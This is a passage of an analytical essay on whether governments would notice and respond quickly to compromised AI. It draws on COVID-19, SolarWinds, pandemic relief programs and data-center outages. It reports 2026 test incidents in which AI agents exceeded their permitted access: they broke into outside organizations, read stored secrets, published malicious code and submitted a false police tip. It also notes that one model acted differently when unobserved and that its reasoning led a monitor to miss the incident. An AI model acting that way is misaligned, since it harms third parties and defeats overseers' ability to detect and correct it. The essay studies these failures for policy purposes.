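Taiwan was one of those few. In the early hours of 31 December 2019, Lo Yi-chun, a deputy head of its disease control agency, read a post on an online forum that relayed the warnings from doctors in Wuhan. The agency asked the WHO and the Chinese authorities for information, and its officials began boarding flights from Wuhan the same day to check passengers for symptoms. Counting from 12 December, recognition took 19 days, and the first decision followed in less than a day. Taiwan set up its epidemic command center on 20 January, a day before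 it found its first case, and banned the export of face masks on 24 January. On 27 January it linked travel records to its health insurance database so doctors could see which patients had recently been in Wuhan. Its legislature did not pass a special COVID-19 law until 25 February, because officials already had most of the powers they needed.

SARS had prepared Taiwan. In 2003, after the disease spread through a Taipei hospital, the authorities sealed the building with more than a thousand people inside. The government later rewrote its infectious disease laws and built a permanent command center. The vice president in 2020, Chen Chien-jen, was an epidemiologist who had been health minister during the SARS epidemic. Officials also distrusted reassurances from Beijing, and because Taiwan is not a member of the WHO, they were used to gathering their own information. Taiwan recorded seven COVID-19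 deaths in 2020, in a population of more than 23 million. Being an island helped Taiwan, although Britain is also an island and benefited little from it.

In 2015, an outbreak of MERS, another coronavirus, killed 38 people in South Korea while tests were in short supply. In response, the country changed the law so that regulators could approve new tests quickly in an emergency. On 27 January 2020, with four known COVID-19 cases in the country, health officials called more than 20 companies to a meeting at Seoul's main railway station and asked them to develop tests. Regulators approved a test about a week later.

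Experience of a past epidemic does not always make a government act quickly. SARS killed 44 people in Canada in 2003, and Canada responded by creating a national public health agency. Canada also had a well-regarded early warning network, in which software scanned the world's news for signs of outbreaks and analysts reviewed the results. The analysts reported the Wuhan outbreak to Canadian officials on 31 December, the day Taiwan began boarding flights to check passengers. But the country's auditor general found in 2021 that the network never issued a formal alert. The number of alerts had already fallen sharply after 2018, when managers changed who had to approve them. The agency kept rating the risk to Canadians as low until mid-March.

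## Whether compromised AI would give a visible signal

Governments that missed the warnings about COVID-19 in January and February 2020 still saw their hospitals filling in March. The second premise of the fast-response argument is that an AI crisis would also have a visible trigger. Whether that is true depends on how the AI goes wrong.

### Open failure, discovery and concealment

An AI system that fails openly gives governments the clearest signal to act. If a benefits system stops paying, or pays everyone twice, people complain within hours. But officials learn from the complaints only that the system is broken, so their first thought is to get it running again, and they may not investigate whose aims it was serving before it broke.

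Sometimes a developer, a tester or a victim catches an AI system doing something it should not, usually by reading records of its actions. Their report is a weaker trigger for government action than a crisis people can see for themselves. Experts can dispute how serious the behavior was and whether it would happen outside a test. Officials may hear about it late, or never, if the people who found it do not tell them.

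AI that conceals what it does would not itself alert a government to a crisis. A risk assessment by Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, warns that an AI model with wide access inside an organization might tamper with the organization's systems or decisions, making serious harm more likely later. Anthropic researchers have also published case studies in which agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves) altered records, hid a code change and mislabeled a transcript. A government whose AI did such things would find out only from a source the AI did not control, such as a bank statement, a paper file or a citizen whose payment never arrived.

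### The 2020 debate about COVID-19 and AI

In the first months of the COVID-19 pandemic, several AI safety researchers argued about whether it showed how governments would respond to dangerous AI. Victoria Krakovna, a researcher at DeepMind, started the debate with *Possible takeaways from the coronavirus pandemic for slow AI takeoff* (Krakovna, 2020). A slow takeoff means that AI transforms the world over years rather than days or weeks. Krakovna used the researcher Paul Christiano's definition, under which world output doubles over some four-year period (growth of about 19 percent a year) before it first doubles within a single year.

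Many people expected a slow takeoff to be safer, because institutions could learn from weaker AI, act on warning signs and agree in time that there was a problem. Krakovna pointed out that institutions had all three opportunities with COVID-19 and mostly wasted them. The lessons from SARS did not carry over well, because people could spread the new virus without symptoms. Most Western countries did not use the warning from China to stock up on protective equipment or build up testing. As late as March, people were dismissing the disease as no worse than flu. Anyone who acted before there was a consensus risked looking hysterical, and Krakovna expected the same with AI.

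Rohin Shah, who summarized Krakovna's post for an AI alignment newsletter, was less worried. He argued that most institutions had acted within about two months, from mid-January to mid-March, which was too slow for a virus but would be fast enough if decisions about AI stretched over several years. He also thought the underlying causes of misalignment would stay much the same as AI grew more powerful, so people could study them in weaker systems. Shah initially added that COVID-19 had posed many new problems, which might excuse some of the failures. When another commenter objected that governments had failed at familiar problems too, he accepted that novelty did not explain much.

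Two of Shah's reservations matter more here than the disagreement with Krakovna. Shah doubted that AI would produce a specific crisis that made governments act faster, as the pandemic had. Shah's optimism also depended on preventing dangerous systems from being built. Shah would be "pretty pessimistic" about a plan to notice failures in powerful AI and then mobilize institutions quickly, which is the plan the fast-response argument relies on.

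Matthew Barnett, another researcher, thought the pandemic was a better guide to a sudden transition than to a slow one. The virus appeared within weeks, whereas in a slow takeoff AI would already be doing much of the world's work, and its effects would be as obvious as those of cars. Krakovna agreed that the comparison was uncertain, and suggested that the response in 2020 resembled a transition lasting months, while the poor preparation in earlier years resembled a slow one. But Krakovna did not think visible AI would make people see the danger. Someone with a robot at home might reason that it wasn't trying to take over the world, so the fears must be overblown.

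Wei Dai, a computer scientist, expected that AI risk would become a partisan issue and that a dangerous AI would easily find human allies to obstruct the response. Americans later divided along party lines over masks and vaccines, which fits this view. A later post, *How humanity would respond to slow takeoff*, looked back over the whole pandemic and predicted widespread misinformation about AI but a middling outcome, on the grounds that crises usually end that way. One reader replied that this is not reassuring if the middling outcome with AI is also fatal.

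Krakovna later noted that Britain delayed locking down against the Alpha variant because ministers did not want to cancel Christmas. Governments generally acted faster against Omicron, though some imposed travel bans when the variant was already spreading at home. Krakovna took the faster response as a sign that institutions can improve with practice, at least when a new warning resembles an earlier one.

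### SolarWinds: a concealed compromise

The US government has already had to deal with a trusted system that had been secretly compromised, though that system contained no AI. Many federal agencies used Orion, software made by the Texas company SolarWinds, to manage their networks and monitor traffic. Intruders broke into SolarWinds' build process and added a backdoor to the software. From late March 2020, customers installed the backdoor through routine updates. The US government later attributed the operation to Russia's foreign intelligence service.

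Orion kept working normally, so its users had no reason to complain. The hidden code could wait up to two weeks before contacting the intruders, and it disguised its messages as routine Orion traffic. The security company FireEye discovered it in December while investigating a theft of its own hacking tools. FireEye considered the intruders' precautions among the best it had ever seen, according to SC Media, but added that persistent defenders could detect them. The Justice Department had nearly discovered the compromise earlier. In late May it noticed suspicious traffic from a server running Orion and had it investigated, Wired reported in 2023, but nobody understood what the traffic meant. No agency understood the compromise in more than eight months, and the intruders had altered the software that agencies used to monitor their networks.

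The government moved fast after the discovery. FireEye published its findings on Sunday 13 December, and the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, issued an emergency order, *ED 21-01*, that night (CISA, 2020). It required civilian agencies to disconnect Orion or switch it off immediately and to confirm by noon on Monday that they had done so. Agencies with the necessary skills first had to copy the machines' memory to preserve evidence. CISA already had the power to order agencies to take any lawful action to protect their information systems, but this power did not cover the Defense Department or the intelligence agencies.

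If we date the onset to late March, recognition took about 262 days, the decision less than one, and delivery of the first step about one more. CISA told agencies to assume that the intruders had also compromised every machine Orion monitored. Three weeks later it was still requiring investigations, with further reports due as late as 25 January. It also warned that even a clean version of Orion carried some risk, because the intruders had studied the code and might know of other weaknesses.

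SolarWinds supports the argument that governments can decide quickly in a crisis, but also the rival view that they may be slow to recognize one. It may also have been easier to handle than compromised AI would be, because CISA could give agencies the name and digital fingerprint of a file to search for. A misaligned AI model has no such file. The cause of its misbehavior is spread through billions of numbers that also produce its normal behavior, and the misbehavior may appear only in certain situations. Agencies could also do without Orion for a while, since their networks would keep running with poorer monitoring.

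### The AI incidents of 2026

In 2026, several AI models broke into real organizations' systems during tests of their hacking skills. The developers had turned off some of the usual safeguards for these tests. None of the targets was a government's own AI, but the incidents show how long people took to notice AI systems doing things that nobody had authorized.

The first case to become public involved OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, and Hugging Face, a website where people share AI models and data. According to the technical report OpenAI published in August, one of its teams noticed in late May that AI agents were leaving messages for one another and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a security tool raised an alarm. Staff traced the activity to a test and decided they did not need to stop it. Late on 4 July, the agents' activity crashed an internal software service.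 Responders investigated the outage the next day and found that someone had taken administrator control of the service. They took it offline and fixed the weaknesses they had found, and testing resumed on 7 July.

The open failure exposed something that two earlier warnings had not, and it prompted a repair, but the leaders in charge of incident response still did not know about the messages between agents or what they meant. Between 11 and 13 July, agents broke into Hugging Face. They also got into OpenAI's own systems and read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for its security monitoring tool, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

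Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an autonomous agent had attacked it, and OpenAI publicly named its own models as the source five days later, according to Tom's Hardware. OpenAI had noticed suspicious activity on 19 July and connected it to the attack on 20 July. It concedes that some early signals could have led to an earlier response.

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to begin searching its own records on 23 July. Anthropic stopped all its hacking tests that day, and by the next day it had found three cases in which Claude models had broken into outside organizations, the earliest in April. The models had been told in their instructions that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had given it to them. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, covers 141,006 test runs. By then Anthropic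 had reached two of the three organizations, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

In one of these cases, the model Claude Mythos 5 published malicious code in a public software library. The library's automatic security checks removed the code after about an hour, but 15 systems had already run it. The checks limited the damage but did not alert Anthropic that its model had caused it.

The first search also missed a break-in from January. Anthropic found it in August, along with more test runs that had internet access, while collecting records for METR, an independent evaluation group. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious.

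By then, Anthropic had changed its mind about the cause. In July it had described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models had repeatedly written in their reasoning that they were in a simulation. On 9 September it concluded that the models had been reckless and had interpreted the evidence in ways that let them continue. When researchers reran parts of the Mythos 5 case with clearer signs that the internet was real, the model mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unmistakable. Anthropic admitted that it should not have relied so heavily on what Claude said it believed. It had taken a day to find the break-ins once the search began, and it took another six weeks to recognize them as misalignment.

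The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, caught similar behavior itself. It reported on 4 August that Mythos 5 had gone beyond the limits of a hacking test and affected real people and organizations. This happened in 9 of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The institute had deliberately allowed internet access, which it no longer does in such tests.

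### The false tip to the Philadelphia police

Of these incidents, a minor one in Philadelphia comes closest to a government receiving false information from AI. On 18 July 2026 Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, was inventing and carrying out sample tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page was on a police site that collects tips about unsolved murders. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the model filled in the form as if it might know something about a case.

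An Anthropic AI model submitted a false homicide tip through a website, which marked it as spam and never forwarded it to Philadelphia police. The police learned about the tip only when Anthropic told them on 7 October (CBS News, *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI*, 2026), 81 days after the model submitted it. The spam filter protected detectives from a false lead, but it also gave nobody in the department a reason to question where the tip came from. A more convincing tip might have reached a detective, who could have wasted days on it without suspecting an AI.

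The police said publicly that unsolved cases involve real victims and grieving families, and that technology companies must stop their systems from sending false information. *Police Furious After an Anthropic AI Model Submitted a Bogus Tip* (Landymore, 2026) reports that they were angry at not being told for months. *AI Agent Sends Fake Unsolved Homicide Tip to Philadelphia Police* (2026) reports that police officials also met Anthropic's representatives.

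In a 9 October report, Anthropic included the tip among several kinds of unintended action, some of which involved websites run by federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes the effects as minimal and the behavior as much less serious than the earlier break-ins. The company informed each agency and briefed the White House.

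| Incident | Began | People able to respond learned the cause | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| SolarWinds | Late March 2020 | 13 December 2020 (CISA) | About 262 days |
| Earliest known Claude break-in | January 2026 | August 2026 (Anthropic) | About 7 months |
| Earliest of the three found in July | April 2026 | 24 July 2026 (Anthropic) | About 3 months |
| OpenAI agents at Hugging Face | 11 July 2026 | 20 July 2026 (OpenAI) | 9 days |
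| False police tip | 18 July 2026 | 7 October 2026 (police) | 81 days |

Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in the four break-ins it assessed in September. The models left full records of what they did, and the company missed the break-ins for months because nobody had examined those records closely enough. An AI that hid its actions would presumably be harder to catch. But the developers monitored these test systems lightly, and a government might watch its payment system more closely. Anthropic has since added live monitors, which reliably caught the same behavior in tests.

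### Looking for a fault that nobody has reported

A government can look for a concealed fault by having staff redo a random sample of an AI system's decisions by hand. If the system slants a share p of its decisions, the chance that n checks include at least one slanted decision is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

Suppose the system slants one decision in every 1,000. Staff would have to redo about 3,000 decisions, chosen at random, to have a 95 percent chance of including a slanted one. That would take 30 days at 100 decisions a day, or three days at 1,000 a day. Staff would also have to notice that the decision was wrong, and a single wrong decision may look like an ordinary mistake.

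The calculation fails if the system can tell which decisions people will check, because it can then behave well on those. Mythos 5 gave some reason to worry about this. When researchers asked it about the break-in, it was more willing to admit possible harm if they told it no outside observer would see its answers.

Checking with a second AI is cheaper but can introduce the same weakness. Anthropic tested monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of sabotage or extreme recklessness. The monitors would have caught the other main incidents but missed the one involving Mythos 5, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat the incident as a simulation. The library that removed the malicious code had examined the code itself. A government would do better to compare an AI's decisions with independent evidence, such as bank records, than to read the AI's explanations of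 them.

### Whether the incidents acted as a trigger

The disclosures arguably did serve as a visible signal. Within two days of OpenAI's disclosure, a competitor had stopped its hacking tests and was searching its own records. OpenAI isolated the model most responsible for its incident and delayed its largest planned training run while it checked its safeguards. After the October findings, Anthropic cut off live web access for its internal evaluations (Southern, 2026, *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*). Members of Congress wrote to Anthropic on 10 August, 11 days after its first disclosure, and bills followed. One organization's action seems to have prompted others to act, as with the lockdowns of March 2020.

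But the incidents did not lead officials and the public to agree that there was an emergency. Most of the quick decisions were companies' decisions about their own tests. Congress was still trying to get information. Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who had led the August letter, found the reply he received two weeks later insufficient. In a second letter, Casar (2026) complained that Anthropic had not said how often its models had acted outside their permitted environments in the past year, or which internal systems a compromised model could reach. He also saw no sign that the company would ever have found the break-ins without OpenAI's disclosure.

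The second reading fits the evidence better for governments, and the first for the companies. That supports Shah's doubt that a crisis mode would switch on. Shah was also partly right that the causes would be familiar, since Anthropic had seen milder forms of the same behavior in earlier models. But that knowledge was not enough, because Anthropic had not learned from its pre-release tests that the problem was this severe. Barnett's comparison with cars holds for AI's effects on the economy but not for these break-ins, which some victims did not notice. The incidents hardly test Dai's prediction about human allies, because the models were only trying to complete their assigned tasks.

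The weak government response does not prove that officials would ignore something worse. The damage was small, and declaring an emergency over a tip in a spam folder would have been absurd. Officials would surely have reacted faster if an AI system had cut off a city's electricity. But a compromised system could do lasting harm through many small actions, none much more alarming than the tip. Officials would then have to decide that the pattern was an emergency before any single event had convinced the public.

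## Carrying out emergency measures when state systems work and when they fail

Before an agency can pay money that a law grants to every adult, it needs a list of the adults, a place to send each payment, software to calculate the amounts and staff to handle the cases the software can't. The fourth premise of the fast-response argument is that these systems and staff would carry out the government's orders. They mostly did in 2020, when governments suddenly had to support millions of people whose workplaces had closed, but some programs paid within two weeks of becoming law and others took more than three months.

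### American relief payments

The CARES Act of 27 March 2020 gave most American adults up to $1,200, plus up to $500 for each child under 17. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax agency, put the first payments into bank accounts 14 days later, on 10 April. When Congress had last ordered such payments, in 2008, the first ones took 75 days, according to the IRS's *A message from the Commissioner* (2020). The agency made the 2020 payments with more than 90 percent of its buildings closed and over 47,000 employees working from home.

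The IRS could move quickly because the act based the payments on tax returns for 2018 or 2019, which the agency already held. A single person with an income of up to $75,000 got the full $1,200. The payment fell by $5 for every $100 above that, reaching zero at $99,000. A computer could calculate the payment from a few lines of a return, and many returns also listed a bank account. Tax Notes reports that the IRS also used procedures left over from 2008 for the first three batches. By 5 June it had made nearly 159 million payments worth about $267 billion, three-quarters of them by direct deposit, according to the Congressional Research Service (2020).

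People outside the tax records were harder to pay. An estimated 12 million had incomes too low to require a return, so most of them had to register. The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration's *Implementation of Economic Impact Payments* (2021), an audit of the program, describes how the IRS built an online form, wrote to about 9 million people and contacted 4,598 homeless shelters. By 21 November, almost eight months after the act, the IRS had accepted about 8.5 million short returns through the form. About 13 million other people got a paper check even though another part of the Treasury already had their bank details. The law let the IRS take such details from only three benefit agencies, and these people received their benefits from other agencies.

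The auditors found that the IRS had calculated 98 percent of payments correctly. But by mid-July it had sent nearly $5.5 billion, about 2 percent of the total, to people who were probably not entitled to it. Almost half of these 4.4 million payments went to people who had died. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2020), IRS officials had raised this possibility while Congress was drafting the act, but the agency's lawyers decided that it could not refuse to pay someone who had filed a return. The Treasury took the opposite view in May and had the dead removed from the payment files, which at first also stopped payments to some of their living spouses. The IRS relied on people to send the money back, and by 1 October they had returned about $80 million of the $5.5 billion.

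Congress ordered a second round of payments on 27 December 2020, and the IRS sent 147 million of them two days later. It had to hurry because it was about to shut down its processing systems to prepare for the new tax season. Over the summer, staff had tried to correct the bank details on file so that more people would get their money directly, but a data error replaced many of them with details of temporary accounts, which tax preparers use to deduct their fees before passing on a refund. As a result, nearly 13 million payments, about 9 percent, went to the wrong accounts. The IRS learned of the error when people looked up their payment online and saw an account they didn't recognize. Some banks and tax companies redirected the money and others sent it back. The IRS planned to repay the last 2.9 million people electronically by 3 February, 38 days after the law.

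### American unemployment benefits

The same act expanded unemployment benefits, which each state pays through its own system. States took an average of 25 days to start paying the $600 weekly supplement to existing benefits, 38 days to start paying self-employed people and others who had not qualified before, and 50 days to start paying people who had used up their normal benefits. These averages come from the Department of Labor Office of Inspector General's *COVID-19* (2021), which found that individual states took from 3 to 111 days to start a program.

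The averages also make the states look faster than they were, because they measure only the wait until one person was paid. The auditors examined 12 states closely against the normal standard, which is that 87 percent of new claimants should receive their first payment within 21 days. Nine states missed it for the newly eligible workers, and the other three could not supply usable data.

New claims had risen to ten times their usual level within two or three weeks. The auditors blamed the delays on old computer systems, too few staff and late guidance from the federal government. Route Fifty's *Labor Department IG* (2021) reports that they found a "clear correlation" between modern systems and faster first payments. States with modern systems may have been better run in other ways, but old software could plausibly have slowed the work. Congress had already chosen a flat $600 partly because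 officials doubted that many states' computers could calculate a percentage of each person's former wages.

More staff would have helped, but they were hard to add quickly. A later audit by the Department of Labor Office of Inspector General (2025) found that the federal government had given states money they could spend on staffing but did not measure what difference it made.

These were also the programs that lost the most to fraud. GAO's *Unemployment Insurance* (2023) estimates that fraudulent claimants took between $100 billion and $135 billion during the pandemic, or 11 to 15 percent of all unemployment benefits. States had recovered about $1.2 billion of it. The program for self-employed people at first accepted applicants' own word that they had lost work, and 40 percent of the states that answered the federal auditors had not made all the required checks against other records, such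 as employers' lists of new hires. Slow delivery did not mean careful delivery, because states were short of the staff and usable data they needed both to pay people and to check their claims.

### Britain's furlough scheme

On 20 March 2020 the British government promised to pay 80 percent of the wages of employees who had no work to do, up to £2,500 a month, if their employers kept them on. It had no existing scheme for doing this. Officials had planned for the health effects of a pandemic but not the economic ones, so the Treasury drew on its plans for financial rescues and on German experience. The tax authority, HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), opened the scheme to employers on 20 April. Its staff built the computer system in four weeks, when a major project normally took about 18 months, according to the National Audit Office's *Implementing employment support schemes in response to the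 COVID-19 pandemic* (2020). Tax Journal reported that employers who claimed on the first day had their money by 28 April, 39 days after the announcement.

The legal order came late in this process. The Coronavirus Act of 25 March allowed the Treasury to direct HMRC to run the scheme, and the Treasury issued the direction on 15 April, as the National Audit Office notes. By the definition of delivery time used so far, delivery took only 13 days, because officials had done most of the work before the decision was binding. Many employers had also kept staff on in March because they believed the government would repay them in April, so the scheme was saving jobs before it paid out anything. A less trusted government would have had to start paying before the scheme had that effect.

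Germany and France paid sooner because they already had schemes for workers on short hours. Eight of nine other countries that the auditors compared with Britain had something they could adapt. The nearest equivalent in Britain was HMRC's tax records, and HMRC accepted only people who appeared in them. This kept out invented employees, but also around 400,000 short-term workers who were between jobs and 200,000 newly self-employed people.

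HMRC aimed to pay within six working days, which left little time for checks. It did not ask for the amount claimed for each employee before paying, and it had no power to recover overpayments until July. In the auditors' survey of furloughed employees, 9 percent admitted working at their employer's request, against the rules. The National Audit Office's *Delivery of employment support schemes in response to the Covid-19 pandemic* (2022) gives a later estimate of £4.5 billion in fraud and error out of £96.9 billion, for the furlough scheme and a similar one for the self-employed. About half of that estimate, £2.3 billion, was for furloughed employees who were working.

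HMRC could have prevented some of this without slowing the payments. It considered telling employees that their employer had claimed for them, which would have let them report false claims, but decided there were too many people to contact. It also decided against publishing the names of employers that claimed, in case this put off honest ones. It intended to do both in the scheme's planned successor.

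| Program | Days to first payment | Counted from | Money or payments that went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| US relief payments, first round | 14 | Law | About 2 percent of the money, to people probably not entitled |
| US relief payments, second round | 2 | Law | About 9 percent of payments, to the wrong account |
| US $600 unemployment supplement | 25 (average) | Law | 11 to 15 percent fraud across all unemployment benefits |
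| US benefits for the self-employed and others | 38 (average) | Law | As above |
| US extra weeks of benefits | 50 (average) | Law | As above |
| British furlough | 39 | Announcement | About 4.6 percent fraud and error, including the self-employed scheme |

The last column mixes different kinds of error, so it gives only a rough comparison. The differences in speed reflect how much each agency had to find out. The IRS needed no new facts about most people to send relief payments. HMRC needed employers to say which of their staff had stopped working. State unemployment offices had to find out whether millions of individuals had lost their work, including many who had never dealt with those offices before.

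Even with a legal deadline, the government needed this kind of information and the staff to process it. The CARES Act required the Treasury to make its first payments to support airline wages within 10 days, but only to airlines whose requests it had approved. By day 29, the Treasury had paid $12.4 billion to 93 airlines, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Treasury and Federal Reserve Financial Assistance in Title IV* (2020).

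Britain is still recovering money it lost to fraud and error in its pandemic schemes. HM Treasury's *Pursuing Recoveries and Preventing Reoccurrence* (2025), by the Covid Counter Fraud Commissioner, Tom Hayhoe, puts the total loss at £10.9 billion, of which the government had recovered £1.8 billion. The employment schemes account for about £5 billion of the loss, according to the Aberdeen & Grampian Chamber of Commerce. Hayhoe accepts that some of the risk was reasonable given the need for speed. He recommends that governments appoint an official to challenge decisions made in a crisis, and that they set aside money for dealing with losses afterward when they approve an emergency program.

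### Costa Rica, 2022

The computers in all these programs were slow or held the wrong data, but they still worked. On 18 April 2022 Costa Rica's finance ministry had to switch off its main systems after a ransomware attack, in which attackers encrypt an organization's files and demand money to unlock them. Conti, a Russian-speaking criminal group, had demanded $10 million, which President Carlos Alvarado refused to pay. The ministry lost its online tax system and the system that customs officers used to clear goods, and Conti then attacked other public bodies.

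Alvarado was about to leave office and did not declare an emergency. His successor, Rodrigo Chaves, declared one on 8 May, his first day as president and 20 days after the shutdown. The decree made it easier for public bodies to spend money and buy equipment. Chaves said the country was at war with the attackers. The United States, Spain and several technology companies sent help.

The ministry fell back on paper and email. Importers filled in customs forms by hand, and containers piled up at the ports because officers could not process the forms as fast as the computers had. The ministry postponed tax deadlines. It had also lost the system that paid many public employees, so it reused old payroll data, and thousands of teachers received the wrong amount or nothing. The tax system returned in mid-June, after about eight weeks, and the customs system in late June, after more than nine.

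Chaves issued his decree in a day, but the systems took another five to seven weeks to return. Declaring the emergency on 18 April might have brought help sooner, but rebuilding the servers would still have taken more than a day. On 31 May, while the emergency was in force, a second group attacked the social security fund, which runs the public hospitals. Staff shut down the digital medical records and went back to paper, and patients missed tens of thousands of appointments.

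A paper fallback also leaves work to catch up on. If d cases arrive each day, clerks can handle c of them by hand, and the outage lasts t days, the backlog is (d − c) × t. If the restored system can process r cases a day, clearing the backlog takes

(d − c) × t / (r − d) days.

Suppose 1,000 customs declarations arrive each day, the system is down for 30 days, and clerks can process only 400 a day without it. The backlog grows to 18,000. If the restored system can handle 1,200 a day, it needs another 90 days to catch up, three times as long as the outage. A government can shorten the recovery by dropping some of the work, as Costa Rica did when it postponed tax deadlines and Britain did with its prisons in 1980.

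### South Korea, September 2025

On the evening of 26 September 2025, a lithium-ion battery caught fire at a government data center in Daejeon while workers were moving the backup power supply away from the servers. Officials had ordered the move to reduce the risk of fire. Firefighters took about 22 hours to put the fire out. It destroyed 96 government systems, and operators switched off the center's other systems to protect them from the heat.

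The government set up a disaster headquarters the next day, and on 28 September President Lee Jae-myung apologized to the public. Officials first announced that they had lost 647 systems, then raised the number to 709 on 9 October. The full list was in a management system that had gone down with the others. Until they restored it, almost two weeks later, officials did not know exactly what they had lost and relied partly on what staff could remember.

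Clerks at local government offices could still issue certificates over the counter. Travelers showed plastic identity cards instead of the ones on their phones, families booked cremations by telephone, and the tax authorities extended deadlines. The government told people about the alternatives through two private web companies, Naver and Kakao. The post office's banking service, which many people needed before a major holiday, came back within about two days, but other services took much longer.

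| Time since the fire | Systems restored (approximate) |
|---|---|
| 1 week | Just under 20 percent |
| 2 weeks | 30 percent |
| 3 weeks | 50 percent |
| 4 weeks | 70 percent |
| 5 weeks | 90 percent |
| 7 weeks | 98 percent |

(The first figure is a share of the original 647 systems and the others are shares of 709.) The last few systems returned at the end of December, about three months after the fire. Staff prioritized the most important services, so the public got back more of what it needed than the early percentages suggest.

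Some data was never recovered, including civil servants' working files on G-Drive, a shared drive that held about 858 terabytes and had no outside copy. Officials said it was too large to back up in the usual way. The ministry in charge of government personnel, which had told its staff to keep all their work on the drive, lost the most.

South Korea had reason to expect a failure like this. In October 2022 a battery fire at a private data center cut off Kakao, whose messaging service most of the country uses. The head of the government's data centers said afterwards that if the Daejeon center went down, the government could restore its services within three hours. A backup center meant to take over was still not in full operation in 2025. Leaders recognized the emergency at once and needed no new law, but recovery depended on having working duplicates elsewhere, which few systems had.

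### The United States, November 2026

The American outages of November 2026 had several causes and mostly ended within hours. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) lists the main outages. On 11 November Microsoft's email and office services failed around the world. Two days later a fault in the network of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs air traffic control, stopped takeoffs nationwide for more than four hours, the longest such stop in 25 years. On 16 November a software bug delayed payments at the bank JPMorgan Chase. The next day the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, lost an internal network that carries classified information.

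The FAA had the simplest fallback of any organization in these cases, which was to keep planes on the ground until it could direct them safely. This works for a few hours but costs airlines a great deal, since they had to cancel or delay flights well after the stop ended. Other parts of government can't stop work safely. A benefits office that stops everything until it can trust its computers leaves people without money for food.

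The administration said within days that there was "zero" indication that the outages were linked or that attackers had caused them, and the companies agreed. They were probably right, since most of the companies could point to a specific fault. Microsoft traced part of its failure to a hidden defect in a network fix it had started to install in the summer, and said that AI had not caused it. But only the organizations that ran the failed systems could examine them, so the public had to take most of this on trust. On 24 November a person familiar with the matter told the Associated Press that attackers had broken into an unclassified Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) system that handles publicly available information. The government's statement about the outages did not cover this breach.

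AI contributed indirectly to at least one of the failures. It had recently helped to find serious flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs many of the world's websites, and organizations were rushing to install the fixes. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said that some systems had failed to restart after this work, and that this had happened at the NSA. The agency described the incident as scheduled routine maintenance.

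Frequent outages make it harder to notice an attack. *What's Behind the String of Tech Outages Disrupting Business and Travel* (McMillan, 2026) reports that security companies were turning away work and that people were struggling to tell attacks from the updates meant to prevent them. Suppose 50 systems fail in a month after routine updates, and someone has tampered with one of those systems. If investigators have time to examine only five, chosen at random, they have a 10 percent chance of picking the one that was tampered with. Hurried updates are also risky, since intruders reached SolarWinds' customers through a routine update in 2020.

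### Ukraine's data abroad

Ukrainian law used to require the government to keep most of its data on computers inside the country. This made sense in peacetime, but in a war a few missiles could destroy the state's records. On 17 February 2022, a week before the Russian invasion, parliament changed the law so that the government could use commercial cloud services, which can store data in other countries.

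On the day of the invasion, staff from Amazon's cloud business met Ukraine's ambassador in London and listed the records the country most needed to protect, including those on property, population and taxes. Within two days, Amazon had flown suitcase-sized storage devices to Poland, and couriers took them into Ukraine. Officials copied data onto the devices, sent them back across the border and uploaded the contents. Some ministries sent their data directly over the internet. Microsoft reported in June 2022 that the government had moved many of its most important operations to the cloud within ten weeks, and that an early Russian missile strike had hit a government data center.

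Officials and legislators took some time to allow this, but they did so before the invasion, so the delivery could start on the first day. Ukraine was lucky that parliament did not wait two more weeks. Ministries would then have had to choose between breaking the law and leaving the data where it was, although martial law might have given them a way around this. The arrangement also depended on foreign companies that wanted to help, and Amazon and Microsoft did much of the work free of charge.

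In December 2024 Russian hackers attacked the Ukrainian justice ministry's registers of property, businesses, births and marriages. The ministry shut the registers down and took about a month to restore them fully, while clerks recorded births and marriages on paper. The hackers claimed that they had also deleted backup copies in Poland. Ukraine recovered its data, but an attacker who has the administrator's password may be able to reach a copy in another country as easily as a local one.

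### What officials could still believe

Everyone affected by these outages knew about them almost immediately. A fire sets off alarms, and passengers notice when no planes take off. Ransomware attackers have to announce themselves to get paid. Conti seems to have been inside Costa Rica's network for about a week before the ministry shut its systems down. The group might have stayed much longer if it had only wanted to watch or alter records.

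Officials could also trust the systems that were still running. When South Korea's post office bank came back online, nobody had reason to doubt the balances. Costa Rican importers could email their forms without worrying that someone would change the figures. Ukraine's ministries copied their registers abroad, assuming the entries were correct. If someone had altered the land records a year earlier, the copies that couriers carried abroad would have contained the same alterations, and the government would have relied on them.

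Restoring a backup has the same weakness. If an agency keeps nightly copies for 30 days and discovers tampering 80 days after it began, all of its copies were made after the tampering started. The agency can still rebuild its records from paper, or from records kept by banks and other outsiders, but this takes much longer than restoring a backup.

Among these cases, the IRS's payments in December 2020 are the closest example of a system that keeps running while giving false results. The agency's computers recorded 13 million payments as sent, but the bank details behind them had been wrong since the summer. The IRS learned of the error soon after the payments went out because the people affected were expecting a known sum and could see that it had gone to an account they didn't recognize. If the error had instead taken $5 from each payment, the money would have reached the right accounts,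 and far fewer people would have had a reason to call.

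## What compromised AI could do to an emergency response, step by step

A missing $5 in each payment would be even harder to notice if the software that sent the money had also estimated how much people needed and drafted the law that set the amount. Governments now use AI at each of these stages, though in most places people could probably still do the work themselves.

### How far governments rely on AI

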